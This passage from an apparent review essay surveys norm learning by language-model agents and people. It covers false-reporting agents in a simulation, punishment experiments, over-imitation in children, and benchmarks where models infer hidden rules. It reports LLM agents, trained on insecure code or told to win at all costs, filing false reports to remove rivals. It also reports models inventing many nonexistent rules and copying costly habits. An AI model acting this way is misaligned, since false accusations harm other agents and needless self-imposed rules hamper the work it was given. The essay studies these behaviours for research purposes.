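These accounts are of limited use if many of the sanctions are dishonest. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated language-model agents that can report each other for breaking norms. The agents' prompts state the norms, so the agents don't have to learn them. In the three settings, they market products on social media, compete for users as chatbots, and fish in a shared lake.

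Half of the agents in each simulation are "bad". Some have instructions to win at all costs, and in some versions the instructions also encourage them to misuse the reporting system. Others have no such instructions, but the researchers trained them on bad advice and insecure computer code, both unrelated to the three settings.

In the simplest system, any report removes its target. The bad agents with the harmful training filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake setting, the same kind of agent mostly reported real offenders. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a marketer gains from removing any competitor, whereas a fisher gains most from removing those who overfish. A selfish sanction can therefore be good evidence of a norm if the violation also harms the punisher.

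The researchers tried several remedies. In the first, a small language model checks each report before anyone is removed. A harsher version also removes the reporter if the check rejects the report. The other two keep a reputation for each agent, based on its *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports:

reputation = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

Each agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and a check takes place only when the reputations of the agents who reported someone add up to at least 2/3. Under the stricter formula, an agent's first rejected report counts as *k* rejections, the second as 2*k*, the third as 3*k*, and so on. After five confirmed and five rejected reports, an agent has a reputation of 0.54 under the simple formula and 0.13 under the stricter one with *k* = 3. At 0.13, it would take reports from six such agents to trigger a check.

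The next table shows how well each system distinguished the two kinds of agent when the bad agents were those with the harmful training. A score of 1 means the system removed agents that had violated a norm no faster than those that hadn't.

| Response to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove the reporter if the report fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
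| Simple reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Stricter reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing reporters did worse than chance among the chatbots, because good agents also make mistakes and the checker sometimes rejects accurate reports. The stricter reputation system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. These scores measure which agents the systems removed, not whether the agents that stayed violated the norms less often.

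A learner could borrow this idea and trust each sanction according to the punisher's record. But a newcomer can't tell a false accusation from a true one, because unlike the checker, it doesn't know the norms. It would have to rate punishers by how well they agree with each other, much as the normative module rates chieftains by how well they agree with the villagers. That works only if most of the punishers are honest, or at least dishonest in different ways.

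### What the learner must represent

Suppose Skymeadow's chieftain asks for plums after a year of apples. A learner that has identified who holds authority, as the normative module should, would switch to plums immediately. An agent using the Classifier Norm Model, which represents only what the group has punished, would keep disapproving of plum-pickers until the pattern of punishment changed, or indefinitely if its classifier had stopped learning.

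The newcomer has seen a year of people picking apples and a year of people obeying the chieftain. These precedents now conflict, and on the theory of Leibo and colleagues, what she does depends on which one the situation brings to mind. On Puelma Touzel's account, she has to predict how the others will respond to the announcement. If she expects them to keep picking apples, the chieftain's words are no reason to do anything else.

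The accounts also disagree about whether a learner needs rewards. Leibo and colleagues leave rewards out, while the others assume agents weigh gains against losses. Hadfield and colleagues require the most of their agent, which must track what the group disapproves of, how the group punishes and how its members behave. The agent must also comply even when it could get away with a violation.

An agent that only complies with norms often doesn't need to settle these questions. It can avoid anything that either the chieftain or the villagers object to, though it will sometimes be too cautious. An agent that also punishes others has to commit to one view of the norm. If it criticizes someone for ignoring the wrong chieftain, it adds another misleading sanction to the evidence that the next newcomer learns from.

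## What people learn from watching others punish

The berry-game agents and the Classifier Norm Model (CNM) are based on assumptions that experiments on people can check. The first is that a learner can work out what a group disapproves of from its sanctions. The second is that experience of punishing one violation helps in punishing others. The third, made in the CNM, is that every agent wants to punish what its group punishes.

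### Judging the punisher along with the act

Radkani and colleagues described invented societies in which an authority catches someone doing something with a made-up name, such as "daxing", and punishes him harshly, mildly or not at all. Participants rated how wrong the act was and what they thought of the authority, both before and after learning how the authority responded.

In the first experiment, 358 people judged an act more wrong, on average, if the authority punished it than if the authority did nothing. The effect was large when they knew nothing about the act but had read that the authority cared about justice. It was about half as large, judging by the regression coefficients, when they had read that the authority didn't particularly care about justice. Participants who already believed the act was harmless barely changed their minds, and concluded instead that the authority was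 biased against the offender.

Repeated punishment doesn't always bring observers to agree. In a later experiment, participants saw the authority harshly punish four people for the same act on four consecutive days. By the end, those who initially thought the act wrong nearly agreed with those who had no initial opinion but trusted the authority. But those who initially thought the act harmless still rated it about 2 points less wrong, on a seven-point scale, than those who initially thought it wrong. These two groups had also come to disagree about the authority, by about 1.7 points.

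Like the CNM, people learn to classify behaviour from the sanctions they see, but they discount sanctions from a punisher they distrust, whereas the CNM weights all sanctions equally. This difference matters less for an agent that only needs to avoid punishment. A participant who thought daxing was harmless could still see that people get punished for it.

### Picking up a way of punishing

*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (published in January 2026) tests whether people who watch others punish some violations carry the lesson over to different ones. The 314 participants were adults in Quebec, 93% of them women, whom the researchers recruited through Facebook. The experiment had three stages:

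1. Each participant read 17 short scenarios, such as a parent swearing at a daycare. She rated how inappropriate each was and chose a reaction: do nothing, speak badly of the person to someone else (gossip), avoid the person in future (exclusion) or make a derogatory remark (confrontation).
2. She read 22 new scenarios, guessed how an earlier participant had said he would react to each, and then saw that person's real answer. The researchers had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 showed the same punishment, which depended on her condition. Only three were "do nothing".
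3. She answered the original 17 scenarios again.

Participants initially chose to do nothing 73% of the time, so the group they saw in the second stage was much more punitive than their own. The table gives the estimated chance of choosing each punishment before and after they saw that group.

| Mostly saw | Gossip | Exclusion | Confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 2.55% → 5.97% | 0.54% → 0.67% | 0.74% → 0.83% |
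| Exclusion | 3.37% → 4.38% | 1.24% → 2.66% | 1.30% → 1.38% |
| Confrontation | 2.62% → 3.58% | 0.56% → 0.83% | 1.00% → 1.64% |

(These are a statistical model's estimates for a typical participant and a violation of average severity. The raw rates were higher. Gossip, for example, made up 12% of all first-stage answers.)

People who had seen a punishment most often also showed the largest increase in choosing it. For gossip, this increase was significantly larger than in both other conditions, but for exclusion and confrontation it was significantly larger than in only one. No condition showed participants a group that mostly did nothing, so the general rise in punishment might come partly from answering the same questions twice. The differences between conditions are better evidence of learning, but the choices were hypothetical, participants made them soon after seeing the examples, and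 some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

The lesson transferred to the 17 scenarios in the final stage, which nobody had seen anyone react to. Unlike the transfer in the berry game, this involved no skill, since participants only had to click on "gossip". The result is closer to what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues need for their argument about silly rules, because participants treated a group's reaction to some violations as a guide to how one reacts to violations in general, which may or may not be accurate.

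Participants' ratings of the violations hardly changed. They rose only in scenarios where a participant had switched from doing nothing to punishing, by 0.23 points out of seven. The cause could run either way, since a participant who happened to judge an act more harshly the second time would also be more likely to punish it. Overall, participants became more willing to punish without changing their view of what was wrong. A CNM agent can't learn to change in this way from the public record, because its pseudoreward for punishing is fixed.

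### Punishment with and without words

Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013), in *Punish and Voice*, studied punishment among people who had something to lose. Groups of four played a public-goods game for 30 rounds. In each round, a player chose how many tokens, from 0 to 20, to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, and then saw what each of the others had given. Twelve groups played in each of three treatments, which differed only in rounds 11 to 20:

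- *Punishment*: a player could take 3 units from another player at a cost of 1 to herself, up to ten times per target.
- *Messages*: a player could tell the others how much "one should contribute" and pick one of three reasons: everyone would be better off, it was the right thing to do, or there would otherwise be consequences.
- *Both*: players could punish and send messages.

| Average contribution | Punishment | Messages | Both |
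|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–10 | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| Rounds 16–20 | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| Rounds 21–30 | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

Groups with both tools also punished less than a fifth as often as groups that could only punish, and they earned 31% more over rounds 11 to 20. Only the groups with both tools earned significantly more than they had in the first ten rounds.

Andrighetto and colleagues explain this by the *salience* of a norm, meaning how prominent it is in people's minds. Players learn what the norm is from messages, and punishment keeps it salient by showing that violations have consequences. Groups with messages alone at first contributed about as much as groups with both, but their contributions fell as players saw others ignore the requests and go unpunished. In groups that could only punish, players who lost tokens had to guess how much they should have contributed.

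The researchers then simulated agents that weigh two drives, one to repeat actions that have benefited them and one to follow the norm. The drive to follow the norm strengthens or weakens as the norm's salience changes. The simulation produced similar patterns, which makes the explanation plausible, though a model without salience might fit as well.

The advantage of both tools over messages alone is clear, because those groups contributed similar amounts before the treatments began. The comparison with punishment alone is weaker, because those groups were already contributing 2 tokens less at that stage, about half of the 3.8-token gap in rounds 16 to 20. The difference in the first ten rounds was not statistically significant, but with twelve groups per treatment it could still have affected the result. Andrighetto and colleagues also discuss two experiments whose results count against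 combining the tools on some measures. In one, players could add points of disapproval to material punishment, and cooperation rose, but punishment still reduced the group's earnings. In the other, cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment.

The CNM agents resemble the groups that could only punish, since no agent can tell another what it did wrong. Their public record partly compensates by giving every agent the same large set of examples. The experiment therefore supports giving learners a shared classification, and it suggests that a few painful losses do not convey one well. It is also relevant to Leibo and colleagues' view that a sanction works as information, because harmless messages changed behaviour, though the effect faded within ten rounds.

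### Children who enforce pointless steps

Children also pick up rules when nobody has punished anything. If an adult taps the lid of a box before opening it, many children will tap the lid too, although they can see that this does nothing. Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, which made the unnecessary actions easy to recognize. The children often copied those actions anyway, and older children did so more.

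Children may copy an irrelevant step because they think it is needed, because they want to be like the adult, or because they think it is part of the activity, as kicking the ball is part of football. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, separated these explanations by looking at what children demand of others. They showed 95 children aged three and five how to play simple games that included an irrelevant action on a separate piece of equipment. A puppet then played each game twice, once with the irrelevant action and once without. Children who had thought the action necessary would have no reason to complain when the puppet left it out, since they would see the game work without it, and neither would children who only wanted to be like the adult.

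The children protested only when the puppet left the action out. They protested more if the adult had introduced the game by a made-up name, such as "daxing", than if she had called it "ringing the bells", and with the made-up name they also said that leaving the action out was a mistake. This is good evidence that they had inferred a rule, but weaker evidence of how keen they were to enforce it, because the puppet had made deliberate errors in a warm-up to encourage them to step in.

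Other results fit less well. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of over-imitation among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and had no interaction with the person they copied, and favours the explanation that people assume each step is needed. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* predicted that children aged three to six would copy a pointless action more after watching two people perform it together than after watching one, since joint action looks more like a convention, but the children copied it equally often in both cases.

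Whether children keep copying when it puts them at a disadvantage depends on what they think the activity is for. Zhao (2023) had children watch someone stack materials and collect marshmallows. When building a tower was the explicit goal, they completed it faithfully and gave up marshmallows. When it was not, they kept the custom of stacking first but worked out their own way to collect more. In an older experiment that Keupp and colleagues describe, children kept copying irrelevant actions even in a race, where the wasted time could make them lose.

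A child who scolds a puppet for skipping a tap has learned a rule from others' conduct alone, which the CNM can't do. The child may also have mistaken a habit for a norm, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomer often did.

### Is there a special psychology for norms?

These children corrected the puppet without being paid to. According to Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich's influential 2006 theory, people are born with mental mechanisms for norms. One detects that the local group has a norm and infers its content. Another stores the rule and motivates the person to follow it for its own sake and to punish anyone who breaks it. Among the artificial agents, those in the CNM are motivated to punish but comply only to avoid losses, while Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's are motivated to comply but never punish.

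In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children need no such machinery to start complying with norms, because they learn to do so by ordinary reinforcement. A Victorian child who got smiles for standing when an adult entered the room would come to do it by habit, and eventually to enjoy it. Brain studies fit this account, since hearing that others share one's opinion activates the same reward system as food or money. Heyes attributes early enforcement to children's discomfort at unfamiliar behaviour and to their learning that words like "No!" and "Stop!" make people change what they are doing. Children learn to think about rules as rules only later, through conversation and teaching.

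Heyes accepts that people sometimes want to punish for its own sake. In laboratory games, where the experimenter is always watching, people will pay to punish someone even when the target will never know. But studies in natural settings find that Westerners seldom go to the trouble of punishing a stranger who hasn't harmed them when they think no one is watching, and people in small-scale societies rarely do so unless the offence seriously hurt them or their kin. Enjoyment of aggression also isn't specific to norms or to humans, since rats and hamsters will work for the chance to fight.

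In another of her examples, people who have lived under institutions that effectively punish stinginess give more in later games, but they are no more likely to punish others who give too little. Reinforcement learners would behave the same way, so the designers of both the berry game and the CNM had to reward punishment separately.

### Heyes and her critics

Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) agree with many of Heyes's criticisms of inborn norm machinery but think she goes too far the other way. Two- and three-year-olds enforce norms selectively. Their protests depend, for example, on whether the players agreed to a rule, whether the offender belongs to the group and whether he acted freely. Many of the studies also made the right and wrong actions equally familiar. Schmidt and colleagues attribute this selectivity to a general human capacity to share goals with others, which is richer than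 reward learning but not specific to norms.

Familiarity alone does not easily explain the result of the puppet experiment. Before teaching some of the children the game with the made-up name, the adult had shown them the effect by itself, so the puppet's shortcut should have seemed less strange to them than to the other children, but they objected to it more. Heyes could answer that children have learned from experience that adults approve of exact copying when teaching a named game.

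To decide between these explanations, Heyes proposes rewarding children for doing the opposite of what an adult does, then seeing which puppet they correct. If their protests come from general learning, they should start to object when a puppet copies the adult. In her reply to the critics, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (Heyes, 2023), she complains that existing studies check whether children behave as the shared-goals theory predicts, but seldom test a case where a simpler theory predicts something different. Her objection is fair, and it applies to the evidence on both sides, including her own rereading of it.

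In *Affect Is at the Heart of Norm Psychology*, Birch (2023) imagines talking to a colleague who doesn't yet know that she is about to lose her job. He expects only discomfort from telling her, his explicit reasoning is against it, and silence would be more predictable, yet he feels mounting pressure to be honest. Neither reward learning nor a liking for the familiar seems to explain that pressure. Heyes concedes that she said too little about feeling, but suspects that in his place she would feel a general sense of conflict, like being unable to choose a supermarket queue.

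In *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, Monsó and Moore (2023) question how Heyes's account applies to other species. If a creature needs only to comply and enforce to have norms, many simple animals might qualify. If it also needs language, the account excludes animals by definition, and Heyes still has to explain where words like "inappropriate" came from. Heyes replies that animals can have implicit norms, provided that group members actually reward or punish each other's behaviour, and agrees that she needs to say more about language. By her standard for implicit norms, a group of CNM agents would have them too.

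The dispute casts doubt on the CNM's built-in motivation to punish. Children's protests suggest that people readily enforce a rule when they only have to speak up, but the adult participants in Quebec mostly chose to do nothing about acts they considered inappropriate. Unlike the CNM, an agent modelled on these adults would learn from its group how often to punish and in what way. If Heyes is right that children come to enforce rules partly because adults respond warmly when they do, designers could try leaving out the pseudoreward and letting agents reward each other for enforcement.

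## 2026: Language models that must discover a hidden rule

Language models are trained on text about so many human customs that it is hard to tell when one has learned a norm from the group around it. A model that whispers in a simulated library may only be repeating a custom from its training data. Two studies from late 2026, both co-authored by Gillian Hadfield, avoid this problem by inventing silly rules, which a model can't recall from training. *Reading the Room* (Wynn and colleagues, October) puts a newcomer into a debate whose members shut it out if it breaks a hidden rule. *NormGym* (Li and colleagues, November) puts a newcomer into a grid world where anyone who breaks the rule gets a red X.

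In one grid-world community, agents in orange shirts must leave by the left door, those in green by the bottom door and those in blue by the right. A model is very unlikely to have read about such a community. The debate has 48 rules, ten of which use made-up words, such as writing "drendal" for "and". The other 38 are ordinary instructions, such as using a check mark or writing fewer than 50 words, and models have probably had practice with many of them. But a model can't recall which rule this group enforces, so it still has to discover the rule.

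An invented rule also gives the newcomer no purpose to reason from. Someone starting work in a care home can guess that a rule about quiet corridors protects sleeping residents, and a language model could probably guess it too. Models may therefore learn real norms more easily than these scores suggest. Neither study tests whether models can tell a silly rule from an important one.

### Locked out of the debate

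In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Wynn and colleagues used difficult multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a standard test of expert knowledge and reasoning. Two established members run on GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, and a newcomer runs on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Only the established members have access to the group's rule. The newcomer needs their help because it answers more accurately when it can read their reasoning.

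Each question gets three rounds of discussion. If the newcomer's latest message followed the rule, the members send it their reasoning. If not, they reply "No response." This is a refusal to cooperate, like the boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model, and it doesn't explain what was wrong. There are 50 questions, so the newcomer has up to 150 rounds to learn. At first it mostly watches the members talk to each other, and takes part more often as the questions go on.

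The simplest newcomer has only a memory, which is a record in its prompt of its last ten debates, with the messages it sent and the replies it received. It almost never learned to follow the rule, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model from Anthropic. Its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%.

The researchers then added a component that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the members see it. They call it a normative module, the name that Sarkar and colleagues used in 2024 for a component that worked out which chieftain to obey. They tried four designs:

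- *Direct Edit* rewrites the draft to match the members' past messages and never states a rule.
- *Infer + Edit* reads the members' messages, sums up the rule in a sentence or two, and edits the draft to fit.
- *Contrastive* compares the members' messages with messages of the newcomer that drew a sanction, and looks for a rule that explains the difference.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps notes on what the newcomer believes about the rule and on what each member seems to believe, and combines them into one hypothesis.

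All four designs helped, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the model inside the module. With Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer's messages followed the rule 69% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the best design, at 61%. Infer + Edit varied most, from 63% with Gemma 4 31B to 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. A module that first writes down a rule will repeat any mistake in that rule in every message it edits.

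More elaborate reasoning about other minds did little to improve rule-following. In a smaller test with six rules, Qwen3 8B followed the rule 20.0% of the time with the Theory of Mind module and 21.1% when the module also estimated what each member thought of the newcomer. The added estimate raised the number of model calls per update from five to seven.

### A module or a hint?

Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a component dedicated to norms in addition to memory. But the newcomer with only a memory also lacked information, because its prompt doesn't mention a rule. If the others won't engage, the prompt tells it to find constructive ways to restart the conversation, which a model could easily take as advice to be friendlier. The prompts for three of the modules explain that the members follow a hidden convention, and two of these add that it may be a required word or symbol.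 Direct Edit gets no such explanation, but it is instructed to make the draft resemble what the members write.

An earlier experiment, *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026), shows how much a hint can matter. It gave eight models 38 group chats in which the other members had followed an unstated norm two or three times. In one chat, for example, members answered yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". Nobody sanctioned anyone. The model then wrote a single reply to the latest message. One version of the prompt was an ordinary request for the next message, and another included a hint that the chat might contain a repeated pattern or norm.

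| Model | Followed the norm, ordinary prompt | Followed the norm, with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |

With so few chats, only the two large gains are clearly more than noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every reply, including its own, but the pattern was the same when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge. So two of the models could usually find the norm but often didn't use it until something in the prompt suggested that it mattered.

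The memory-only newcomer should get the same hint before anyone concludes that it needs a module. The hint might help Claude Sonnet a lot and Gemma 3 4B not at all, since it helped only some models in the group chats. When Winiarek and colleagues told models outright to find similar earlier messages and imitate them, scores came close to the maximum. Direct Edit gives its model much the same instruction, which may be why it did best despite being the simplest design.

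### Which rules were hard

Across all modules and models, the newcomer followed some kinds of rule far more often than others.

| What the rule requires | Average rate of following |
|---|---|
| Insert a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Insert a made-up word, or open or close with one | about 45% |
| Use a certain word at least so many times | 42% |
| Replace a common word with a made-up one | 30% |
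| Use a certain word exactly so many times | 17% |

The newcomer followed the rule to include a check mark in 79% of its messages, but the rule to use "true" exactly twice in only 6%. (Another table in the paper's appendix gives lower figures for the same rules, such as 55% for the check mark, but puts them in much the same order.) A check mark stands out in a transcript, and one is enough to follow the rule. Few readers would notice that every message uses "true" twice, and a third "true" breaks the rule.

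A module can find the rule and still get a low score. It might know that "drendal" replaces "and", for example, but let one "and" through in a long answer. A module can also comply without knowing the rule, since a detailed answer may happen to run to three paragraphs. Telling a module the rule and measuring how often it complied would separate failures to find the rule from failures to follow it. Li and colleagues later did this in their grid world.

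Some of the failures may come from the modules' instructions. The Contrastive module's prompt for editing a draft calls for plain text with no special characters, but a third of the 48 rules require a symbol or an emoji. With Qwen3 8B, this module included a required star symbol 79% of the time but never included a required star emoji. Wynn and colleagues note that the module scored zero on many rules, but they don't connect this with the prompt.

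The Contrastive and Theory of Mind prompts also include a check that every message from the newcomer breaks the proposed rule. This check is reasonable until the newcomer starts to comply. After that, some of the newcomer's messages satisfy the correct rule, so the check counts against that rule. The researchers acknowledge this problem for the Theory of Mind module. That module's prompts also include an instruction to ignore differences in length, even though several rules are about length.

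Chance probably matters as well. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit learned to open with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time. The two rules differ only in the nonsense word, so the gap can't be explained by some kinds of rule being harder to learn. Wynn and colleagues suggest that the gap may depend on how the model splits up unfamiliar words or on which messages the newcomer happened to see.

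### Copying the members' habits

In the next experiment, the members also had personal habits that nobody enforced. The group might require a lightning-bolt emoji, for instance, while one member added stars and another kept using the word "side". The newcomer could ignore these habits and still receive the members' reasoning, but it copied the habits anyway, a case of over-imitation. Modules that followed the rule better also copied more, though the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules copied somewhat less than Infer + Edit.

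Many of the models copied habits more often than they followed the rule. This comparison can suggest a preference for habits where none exists, because copying any one of the habits counts as over-imitation, whereas there is only one rule to follow. Suppose a module picks up each of four features independently half the time, and one of them is the rule. It follows the rule in 50% of its messages but copies at least one of the three habits in 87.5%. Such a module can't tell the rule from the habits, which is still Wynn and colleagues' main point, but it doesn't prefer the habits.

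The modules' written rules confirm that the confusion begins before any editing. In the lightning-bolt group, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every message needed a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". It also invented separate uses for them, such as lightning bolts for paragraphs and stars for minor points. In another group, where the rule required a star, the Contrastive module wrote that every message must contain "velmish".

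The newcomer could have found out which of the four candidate features mattered by sending two messages. The first would include two of the features, to see whether the members answer, and the second would test one of the two features still possible. At worst, it would get "No response." twice. But a newcomer that copies everything always gets in, so it never learns which feature mattered, and it has little reason to find out as long as copying has no penalty.

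Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a drawback. They limited the newcomer to 200 words and told both it and the module about the limit. They also gave the members long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out at least twelve numbered steps before answering. A sonnet has more than a hundred words, so a newcomer that writes one has less than half its words left for the question and the rule.

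Accuracy and rule-following dropped steeply with nearly every module and model. Gemma 4 31B, which had done best until then, fell by more than 50% on both measures with every module. The researchers conclude that the models kept copying when they should have stopped. They say children, by contrast, copy less when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the evidence on children is more mixed.

They infer the copying from the fall in performance, however, and don't report how many sonnets the newcomer wrote. Sonnets could also do harm because they fill the transcripts that the module reads, where one required emoji is easier to miss among fourteen lines of verse. A module that never wrote a sonnet might still miss the rule. Counting copied habits under the word limit would show which explanation is right. Either way, a newcomer that had learned the rule from the sanctions alone would have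 had much less trouble.

### Two hundred steps in a café

The newcomer in *NormGym* enters a café on a grid, along with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The others go about their own business and obey a hidden rule, except for one that ignores it, so that the newcomer can watch somebody else get sanctioned. Li and colleagues wrote 50 rules in four families:

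| Family | Rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue at the counter must zigzag |
| Allocation | 11 | Only one agent at a time may stand in a marked zone |

The newcomer can break the rule at any time, but it then gets a red X and loses 20 points, as much as it earns for both goals together. Unlike the memory-only debater, it is told that a norm applies. Its prompt explains what the red X means and asks it to work out what rule the group is following. At each of 200 steps, it receives a picture of the café, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the rule and how confident it is.

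The researchers then stop the newcomer from changing its last guess and test it six times, three times in the café and three times in a place it has not seen, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the most direct route breaks the rule. The newcomer passes only if it reaches both goals without breaking the rule. The next table gives the share of café tests that each model passed, and its last row gives each model's overall result in the unfamiliar places.

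| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% |
| Procedure | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% |
| Coordination | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% |
| Allocation | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
| All rules, café | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% |
| All rules, elsewhere | 51.3% | 40.7% | 16.7% | 88.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed about twice as many tests when it knew the rule, so most of its failures came from not having found it. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly 96% of its goals, counting those it completed with violations, so navigation was not the difficulty. What the models learned carried over fairly well to new places. Four smaller open models passed between 0% and 3.3% of the tests in the café, and their wandering delayed the other agents.

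Each model learned each rule only once, and all its tests for that rule relied on the same guess. The 150 tests in the café are therefore closer to 50 independent results, which gives Claude Opus 5 a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way. Luck could explain its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but almost certainly not its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have since released newer models, which may well do better, but no scores for them on either the debate or the grid world appear to be available.

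### What the human score means

The human score of 88% means that at least one person succeeded on 22 of the 25 rules. It is not an average across participants. Li and colleagues gave two rules to each of 50 people, so about four people attempted each rule, and the score uses the best performance on each. They say they did this to check that people could solve the tasks at all.

The best of four people can look much better than a typical person. If each person had a 41% chance of learning any given rule, at least one of the four would succeed 88% of the time. An average of 41% would be lower than Claude Opus 5's score. Some rules were surely harder than others, so the true average could also be well above 41%. The published figure shows that people can learn most of these rules in the time allowed, but not that they learn them better than the best model.

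### Learning from one's own mistakes

To see what the newcomers learned from, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate every written guess from 1 (unrelated to the rule) to 7 (the same rule in other words). People who checked a sample of 300 ratings agreed with about 70% of them. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly for about 50 steps, then levelled off short of the right answer, even though the newcomers kept breaking the rule and being sanctioned for it.

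The newcomer's guesses improved most just after its own violations, less after it saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. By contrast, most human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

In the researchers' main example, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group, and it kept this hypothesis from step 40 to step 96. During that time, other agents made 173 such moves in its view, about three per step, and none got a red X. Every violation in this world brings an immediate sanction, so one of those moves should have been enough to refute it. GPT-5.6 Sol dropped the hypothesis only when it was penalized itself.

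Ignoring compliance is a serious weakness in a newcomer to an established group, because most of the evidence about the group's norms comes from compliance, as it did for Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian agent.

But part of the gap may come from how the experiment handles memory. The newcomer's written record covers its last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps at which it was sanctioned. For other agents, the record lists only their positions. Someone else's red X appears in the picture for one step, and after that the model has a record of it only if it mentioned it in its notes. A fairer comparison would record everyone's sanctions in the same way.

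The averages are also hard to interpret on their own, because most steps show only compliance and can each teach the learner only a little. An ideal newcomer that learned the whole rule from 150 such steps, rising from 1 to 7, would gain only 0.04 points per step. A single big jump after a rare red X would look much larger. The 173 ignored moves are therefore better evidence than the averages, because they plainly contradicted what the model believed.

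Language models can sometimes learn a norm from compliance. In the group chats of Winiarek and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro saw two or three examples of compliance and no sanctions, and with a hint it followed the norm 84% of the time. In the café grid world, where its prompt also mentions a norm, it did so only 24% of the time. All the evidence in the chats is text and stays in view while the model replies, whereas in the café the model has to notice a pattern in how several figures move and remember it after the pictures are gone.

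### Training helps a little

Li and colleagues also tried to teach the missing skill to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. For example, they might train it on queues that bend one way and test it on a queue that bends another way.

The researchers compared several exercises. In one, the model read the history of an episode and picked the rule from a list. In another, it chose a move that the rule allowed, and in a third, it judged whether another agent's planned move would break the rule. Combining the second and third exercises worked best, raising the share of tests passed from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51). The third exercise alone produced no passes, and the second alone produced one.

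The model got better at the exercises. For example, its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53%, barely above chance, to 80%. But its written guesses still hardly changed when it watched other agents. This may be because the exercises behind the best result rewarded the model for its moves and judgements, not for the accuracy of its guesses. They also used single moments from an episode, so the model had no practice in revising a belief as evidence came in. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might gain more.

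### Do the two studies disagree?

The debaters copied their companions' habits even when it hurt them. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in a similar test in the grid world. Li and colleagues took eight rules on which it had been perfect and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as always using the same exit or pausing after every move. No agent got a red X for departing from the habit. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed perfect on six of the eight and never named the habit as the rule. It did worse on the other two, which forbade a particular door, and in one case it took the pauses as a sign of rules about queueing and right of way.

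GPT-5.6 Sol is one of OpenAI's most capable models, while the modules in the debate ran on smaller ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had also already mastered the eight rules, so a test on rules it found difficult would be more demanding.

The sanctions also differ in how much information they carry. A red X appears on one agent as soon as it makes the wrong move, and there are only five moves to choose from. "No response." applies to a whole message, where the fault might be a missing emoji, one word too many or anything else. The debating newcomer also never sees anyone else sanctioned, because the members always follow their own rule. It therefore has to solve a harder credit assignment problem with less evidence.

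Even so, the results conflict less than they seem to, because Wynn and colleagues counted copied habits, while Li and colleagues counted tests passed. A newcomer that copied the pauses could pass just as well, only more slowly. Li and colleagues also found many invented rules when they looked at what the newcomers believed. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were unrelated to the real rule, and another 29% only restated the model's instructions. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bends left, but added a special exit route and several areas to keep out of.

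The most successful newcomer in the grid world, much like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's, believed in many rules that didn't exist. To pass, it must avoid breaking the real rule, and extra caution seldom interferes with that. The debate with the word limit is the only setting where following extra rules was a serious handicap, and performance collapsed there. The most useful next experiment would be to put GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 into that debate, since it would show whether stronger models drop unnecessary rules when those rules hurt their performance.

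### Following a rule without enforcing it

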